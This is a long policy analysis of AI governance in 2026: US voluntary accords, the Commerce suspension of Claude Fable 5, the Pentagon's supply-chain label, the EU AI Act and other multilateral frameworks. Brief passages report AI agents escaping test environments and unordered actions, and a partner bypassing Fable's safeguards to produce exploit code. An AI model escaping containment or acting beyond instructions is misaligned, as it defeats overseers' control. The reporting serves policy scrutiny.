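Company representatives met officials again around the start of December and accepted some deadlines, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The companies are to set up the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the board committees, which will assess compliance, to meet by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has acted on time, but they don't settle how good the audit has to be.

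Two of the signatories had already promised closer outside scrutiny. On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period and could see a problem develop during training, whereas an auditor might arrive after the company has prepared for the visit. But embedded evaluators can still be weak, depending largely on who chooses and pays them, which systems they may examine, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

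### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump also assigned the Force to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

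The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By mid-October it had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The instruction came with a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

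Trump created the Force himself, so it has no power from Congress to fine a company that doesn't disclose an incident, but Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can investigate companies and take them to court. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the Accord, that the agency was investigating leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The Force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

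The FTC could give the Accord some legal force without a new law. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, and the agency has long brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. If an AI company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could try bringing a similar case. The Accord's vagueness would protect a company that had hired a weak auditor, since it would be hard to prove that the company had promised a better one.

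Ferguson has said that existing laws will be strictly enforced, but he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His position fits the administration's broader policy of punishing bad conduct under existing laws and avoiding new requirements that apply before anything goes wrong.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest use of compulsion came in June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary review. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer networks.

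| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm Eastern Time | Lutnick's letter arrives. Anthropic disables both models for everyone within hours. |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide. |

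The letter therefore led to the roughly 18-day suspension of Fable 5, but it ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone.

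The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The two sides have since given very different reasons for the restrictions.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's version, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) presents alongside Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

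Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something they could already do with a Chinese one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

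To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

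Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power. It called some of this a continuation of earlier work. The arrangement remains formally voluntary, but Anthropic made the promises just after the government had shown that it could take the company's best product off the market.

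### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce normally publishes lists of the technologies that need an export licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately and immediately requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Anthropic case was the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

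Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter cited. One is a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a statute (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits badly, because the letter covered foreigners from every country, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence.

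The harder legal question is whether the nurse received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. Commerce has previously said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

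Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

Rozenshtein finds the order's legal framework plausible at first sight. He suggests that Commerce might treat particular answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberattack tool. That argument would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign use. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Lawmakers would have had little reason to pass it if the existing rules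 clearly covered such use.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with no live dispute to decide. If so, the department could use the same power again without having had to defend it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 and later insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent notices designating it a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to the court filing described in The Vanguard USA's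 *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The label bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Defense Department work. It does not stop other agencies or private customers from using Claude. It has no direct connection with pre-release testing, but it matters to the argument about voluntary policy because the government used a security power in a contract dispute over terms.

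Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, ruling that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised. Good intentions were no defence, because the statute's application depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

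On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. The majority had called the procedural failures harmless because a proper process would not have changed his decision. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

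### Credible threats and unpredictable ones

Compulsory powers could make a voluntary system work better. A developer with a dangerous model has the most to lose from an honest test, and so the strongest reason to decline one. If the government can block the model anyway, the developer gains much less by declining. Events after the June letter give this view some support. Anthropic offered officials more access than before, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman said that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

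But the threat encourages cooperation only if companies believe that cooperating will protect them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had let the US government, its British counterpart and others test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release. The order arrived three days after the launch. Weakness in the old safeguards had led to the ban, but Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing center examined both those and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

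If Sacks is right that officials identified a serious flaw and asked Anthropic to fix it, and Anthropic refused, the order punished a refusal to cooperate, and other developers can avoid the same treatment by making the repairs officials request. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says, almost any model could face a similar order, because users find small gaps in every model's safeguards. The published evidence doesn't show which account is right, so other companies can't tell what the government wants from them.

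They also have reason to wonder whether politics influenced the order. The government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he was facing in court. This doesn't prove Commerce acted for political reasons, but a company trying to predict the next order has to consider its relations with the administration as well as the safety of its model.

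Customers also face this uncertainty. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every internal tool that might send requests to the banned models and every foreign employee who might use those tools, and to prepare for similar orders against other developers. European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

A law could set out the evidence officials need, how long a suspension may last and how a company can appeal. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for something similar, a power to block unacceptably risky models after outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Businesses can also influence a law or a published order while officials are drafting it. Industry objections, including from Sacks, helped delay Executive Order 14409 and preceded the cut in its review period, according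 to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Nobody outside the government had such a chance to comment on the June letter.

Written law isn't always predictable, as the supply-chain cases show. The statute required notice and a chance to respond, and the appeals court excused the Pentagon's failures to meet those requirements. But the litigation produced public reasons and a dissent that Anthropic can use in its next appeal. A company that receives an export control letter has less recourse, because the export control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review of agency action.

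The case for unwritten pressure is strongest in an emergency. If a released model were helping people attack a power grid, officials could not wait for Congress, and Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. Officials can act this quickly and still explain the decision afterwards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce could publish guidance on the threat it saw, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models have the same weakness. This would not require a new law, and developers would know what to fix before a release.

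## What the multilateral frameworks require, and of whom

While the US government relied on agreements, pledges and, in June 2026, a letter that gave no reasons, other governments published what they wanted from AI developers and from each other. The results include a treaty, an EU law, two UN bodies, a G7 code and four summit declarations. Their practical effect depends on who has joined, what they require, whether they are binding, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

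### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council says its member states negotiated the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members. The talks took about two years, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes trade-offs the negotiators made to reach consensus.

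The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2024) places duties on states. Each party must take measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover equality, privacy, transparency and accountability for harm. Each party must also have a way to identify and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether some uses need a ban.

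Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets housing benefit. Under the convention, the city would have to document how it uses the software and give a rejected applicant enough information to contest the decision. The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to an authority. But the convention sets no maximum error rate, and the remedy depends on national law.

These duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A company working in both countries could therefore face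 different rules under the same treaty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear terms make the law less predictable, which matters more because private companies develop so much AI.

States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. According to Opinio Juris, the official explanatory report extends the security exemption to any type of entity, so it would cover a private contractor that analyses intercepted phone calls for an intelligence agency.

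The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion would cover much of the work on unreleased models, which the US testing agreements are meant to cover.

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference can interpret the convention and make recommendations, but it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party may leave after a few months' notice. A government that broke the rules would mainly face criticism from other governments and whatever action its own courts could take under national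 law.

The convention is not yet in force. As of 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, in May. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so it cannot be in force before February 2027.

The Council of Europe counts all the G7 members among the signatories of its AI convention, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The United States signed under Biden on the day the convention opened for signature, but has not ratified it.

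Portfolio explains the delay by noting that ratification can require a vote in parliament and changes to national law, and that governments may be wary of a Conference that would gradually develop shared expectations about how they should behave. The site also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", which has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a statement of support.

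Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act already binds developers of frontier models. Since 2 August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, affecting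 public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps). That is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered in Europe but would not have fallen under the American reporting duty. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing it.

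Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use to train a model, but it cannot know whether the model will pass the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, though. The NSA's benchmark could identify a small model that was unusually good at hacking, while under the EU's rules the Commission would have to notice that model and designate it.

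Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents and possible corrections to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

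These duties are general, so in July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice on how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to assessing four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The US testing center's list of priority risks does not include loss of control or harmful manipulation.

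The Code also requires a signatory to make an initial incident report within two days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and within ten days for a death.

Signing the Code is voluntary. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Fourteen months later, Meta signed the much shorter White House Accord.

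Meta, which refused to sign the Code, still has to obey the Act but must show its compliance another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies do face pressure to sign, because the Code offers an easier way to comply with a compulsory law. But refusing breaks no rule, and Meta's decision shows that a large developer can refuse.

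### How the EU enforces the Act

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's availability in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

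The EU's AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in August, when it sent companies requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

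On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A legal duty to report does little about incidents that a company has missed, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

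The law may not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the law applies only to models on the market. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A company could challenge that interpretation in court. If it won, an unreleased model could cause damage in Europe without any breach of Article 55.

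Virkkunen described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators; that provision comes from the Code. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that its own tests were enough.

The AI Office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter, The Future Society and other campaign groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office does get independent advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Office also has the right to examine models itself, which is a stronger power than anything in the US testing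 agreements, because developers can leave those.

### A regional law with effects abroad

The AI Act is law in the 27 EU member states, and no other government has joined it. It still applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That includes American developers, although the US government had no vote on the law.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can take a model off the European market but not the American or Chinese one. A developer could avoid the Act by not offering its model in the EU, though it would lose a very large market.

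The Act also covers open models that pose systemic risk. Arab48 explains that an open licence can excuse a developer from some documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk group. The US review framework of August 2026 reportedly exempts open models entirely. If a Chinese company offers a powerful open model in Europe, the AI Office can therefore demand safety information from the company, while the US testing center can only download the model and run its own tests.

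Older models have more time. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One of the delayed duties is to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights, and Uuk reports that the Commission is still drafting a template for that assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

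The Omnibus left the duties for systemic-risk models in place and banned AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The rules that the Omnibus delayed mostly cover discrimination and other harms from everyday uses of AI, so the EU rules now in force are closer to American concerns than the whole Act will be in 2028.

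### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report. The report may inform policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss the subject. The Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

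All 193 UN members can take part in the Dialogue, which makes it the most inclusive of these frameworks. It is also among the least demanding, because neither it nor the UN's Scientific Panel on AI can require anything of a state or company. The General Assembly limited both to non-military matters.

The United States has become more hostile to the UN's work on AI. In March 2024, under Biden, it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was also non-binding. In February 2026, under Trump, it voted against appointing the panel's members and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay cast the only other vote against, and 117 countries voted in favour. Since the panel cannot regulate anyone, the administration must object either to the UN having any role in AI governance or to what the panel's findings might lead to.

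### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, the same day Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Officials wrote the code in the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as that year's G7 chair. Its eleven recommended actions for developers include testing for risks before and after release, sharing information about incidents, publishing their models' capabilities and limits, protecting weights from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

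The code is voluntary and applies to companies and other organisations. For more than a year, there was no standard way to check whether they followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system based on a common questionnaire. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

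The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit the companies. Readers can compare how two developers say they test for biological risks, and see if one left a question blank, but they cannot tell whether the tests were good. A company that ignores the code faces no penalty beyond criticism.

The United States helped write the code and has not formally withdrawn its support. But the AI Action Plan names the G7 in its complaints about vague codes and burdensome rules, and the Trump administration has since rejected a French proposal for further G7 work on AI.

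### The summit declarations

Governments have also signed declarations at a series of AI summits. All of them are non-binding.

| Summit | What the main text does | Who signed | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | Recognises that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and supports shared research on the risks | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Signed, under Biden |
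| Seoul, May 2024 | Calls for AI that is safe, innovative and inclusive, and for more cooperation between national testing institutes | 10 countries and the EU | Signed, under Biden |
| Paris, February 2025 | Promotes AI that is open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries and international organisations | Refused, under Trump |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Promotes wider access to AI through voluntary cooperation | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Signed, under Trump |

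At Seoul, 16 companies made separate safety commitments. The declarations create no inspectors or penalties, and most of their promises are too general for anyone to prove a breach. Their main practical result is research, in the form of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the Bletchley summit commissioned and which has continued since.

Trump's government refused to sign the Paris text but signed the New Delhi text a year later. Neither was binding, so legal force cannot explain the difference. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The New Delhi text put more weight on access and voluntary projects, which fit the administration's aim of exporting American technology. Kratsios still told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

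The United Kingdom also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for a different reason. Its government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. So a refusal to sign does not necessarily mean that a government wants fewer international rules.

### How much is binding, and what the binding parts leave out

Many of the multilateral frameworks are as voluntary as US policy. The UN bodies, the G7 code and the summit declarations impose no legal duties. The Council of Europe's convention would bind the states that ratify it, but it was not in force as of early December 2026. The AI Act does bind developers, but it is the law of a single regional bloc. Older treaties, such as those on human rights and biological weapons, still apply when a government uses AI to violate them.

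The Hiroshima questionnaire and the US testing agreements are both voluntary, and neither is clearly stronger. Companies use the questionnaire to give the public their own account of their safety work. The testing agreements give government scientists access to the model, but the public learns very little from them.

The binding parts of the frameworks also largely exempt national security. According to a document on EU Monitor, the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, regardless of who operates them, and the EU leaves that field to its member states. The Act makes a similar exception for military and defence uses. Under these exemptions and those in the convention, most of the rules would not apply to an intelligence agency's own AI system.

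But the exemption covers only what governments do with AI, so the EU can still regulate security risks from commercial models. If a model on sale in Europe can help a customer make a nerve agent, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. EU regulation therefore addresses security as well as rights. The US instruments do not fill the gap left by the exemption, since they provide for examining commercial models for dangers but do not limit how the Pentagon or the NSA uses them.

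The table also includes a recent American measure on incidents. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for responding when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices cover much the same events as the EU's reporting duty, and they apply explicitly to training and evaluation, where the reach of EU law is disputed.

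| Instrument | Who is in it | What it requires | Binding? | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | States must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | Yes for parties, once in force | National oversight bodies and the Conference of the Parties | Talks between states, with no fines |
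| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 27 EU states and any developer that supplies their market | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Yes | The AI Office | Restrictions in the EU and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Detailed steps for meeting the Act's duties | No, but the Act is | The AI Office | Penalties only if the company also breaches the Act |
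| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing from companies | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| G7 Hiroshima code | G7 states and the companies that choose to follow it | Eleven actions on safety, security and transparency | No | The OECD publishes companies' own answers | Criticism |
| Summit declarations | From 11 to nearly 90 signatories | General aims and cooperation | No | Nobody | Criticism |
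| US testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access to models before and after release | No | The Commerce Department's testing center | No set penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 review | Developers that choose to take part | Up to 30 days of government access to the most capable hacking models | No | The NSA and other agencies | No set penalty |
| NIST guidance, including the incident practices | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Steps for managing risks and responding to incidents | No, unless a contract or law adopts it | Nobody, by default | Nothing, by default |
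| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | Auditors that each company hires | Criticism, or a possible FTC case if a company deceives consumers |
| US export controls | Companies under US jurisdiction | A licence for controlled exports | Yes | The Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |

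## The case for voluntary national policy in place of global rules

The Trump administration has stayed out of multilateral frameworks that would have imposed no duties on it, so dislike of binding law can't be its only reason. Its officials make the broader claim that national policy, developed with American companies and shared with chosen partners, can achieve what other governments want from global rules, and do it better.

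### The argument in its supporters' words

Vice President Vance made the economic case in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry (Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025)). His main target was the EU, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). A year later in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios objected to the way global bodies work, saying AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He made the same argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

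In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, argued more positively for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough, which a country gains by letting its companies build and by specialising alongside trusted partners. He contrasted this with the "digital sovereignty" that some governments want, by which he meant control of every layer of the technology within their own borders. At the same event the Deputy Secretary of State, Christopher Landau, dismissed as a "myth" the idea that global AI governance would develop in the UN or in a world AI organisation that China has proposed, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

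Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). So he accepts that AI has risks but disagrees with other leaders about who should manage them.

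Some people outside government share parts of this view. The legal scholar Gary Marchant has written for years about the "pacing problem", technology's tendency to change faster than the law, and favours more flexible instruments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also prefers flexible governance, though he attacked the secrecy of the administration's review framework.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a common type of bank server. Government testers who already have an agreement with the company can examine the model that week, using secret knowledge of how such attacks work, and the developer can fix the model before release. An international body would first have to agree that the problem was its responsibility, and some of its members might be more interested in exploiting the weakness than in fixing it.

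The argument depends on four claims, about speed, expertise, competition and control. Each could be true without the others, and they don't all support the same policy.

### Rules age faster than governments can amend them

In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025), Shamir and Khullar suggest that rapid AI progress may explain why governments were abandoning multilateral safety frameworks, a change they don't welcome. They cite an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would have grown about elevenfold over the two years or so of talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Anthropic's more recent estimate in *When AI builds itself* (2026), a doubling about every four months, implies 64-fold growth over the same period. The convention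 was still not in force two years after it opened for signature.

Fast progress makes a rule obsolete only if the rule depends on something that progress changes. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could become obsolete because developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. But the European Commission can change that number without a new law, and the EU left the details of testing to a code of practice. A rule about purposes can last much longer. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to pathogens made with techniques that nobody had then.

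Supporters of flexible policy can reply that general wording lasts because it leaves the hard questions unanswered. A duty to "assess systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests an engineer should run, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to decide whether a state has broken it.

Before the AI Act's high-risk rules had applied to anyone, EU lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, which supports the claim that legislatures commit themselves too early. But that amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law. Treaties are slower to amend because each party usually has to ratify a change, so slowness is a stronger argument against a detailed treaty than against national or EU law.

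Testing the claim that rules become outdated would require counting the provisions that became useless because models changed, excluding those that were merely unpopular. At least one provision has remained relevant. In July 2025, the EU's code asked developers to assess loss-of-control risks, a year before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models. Voluntary guidance can also become outdated, as NIST's risk framework did when AI agents arrived.

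### A few firms and agencies hold the expertise

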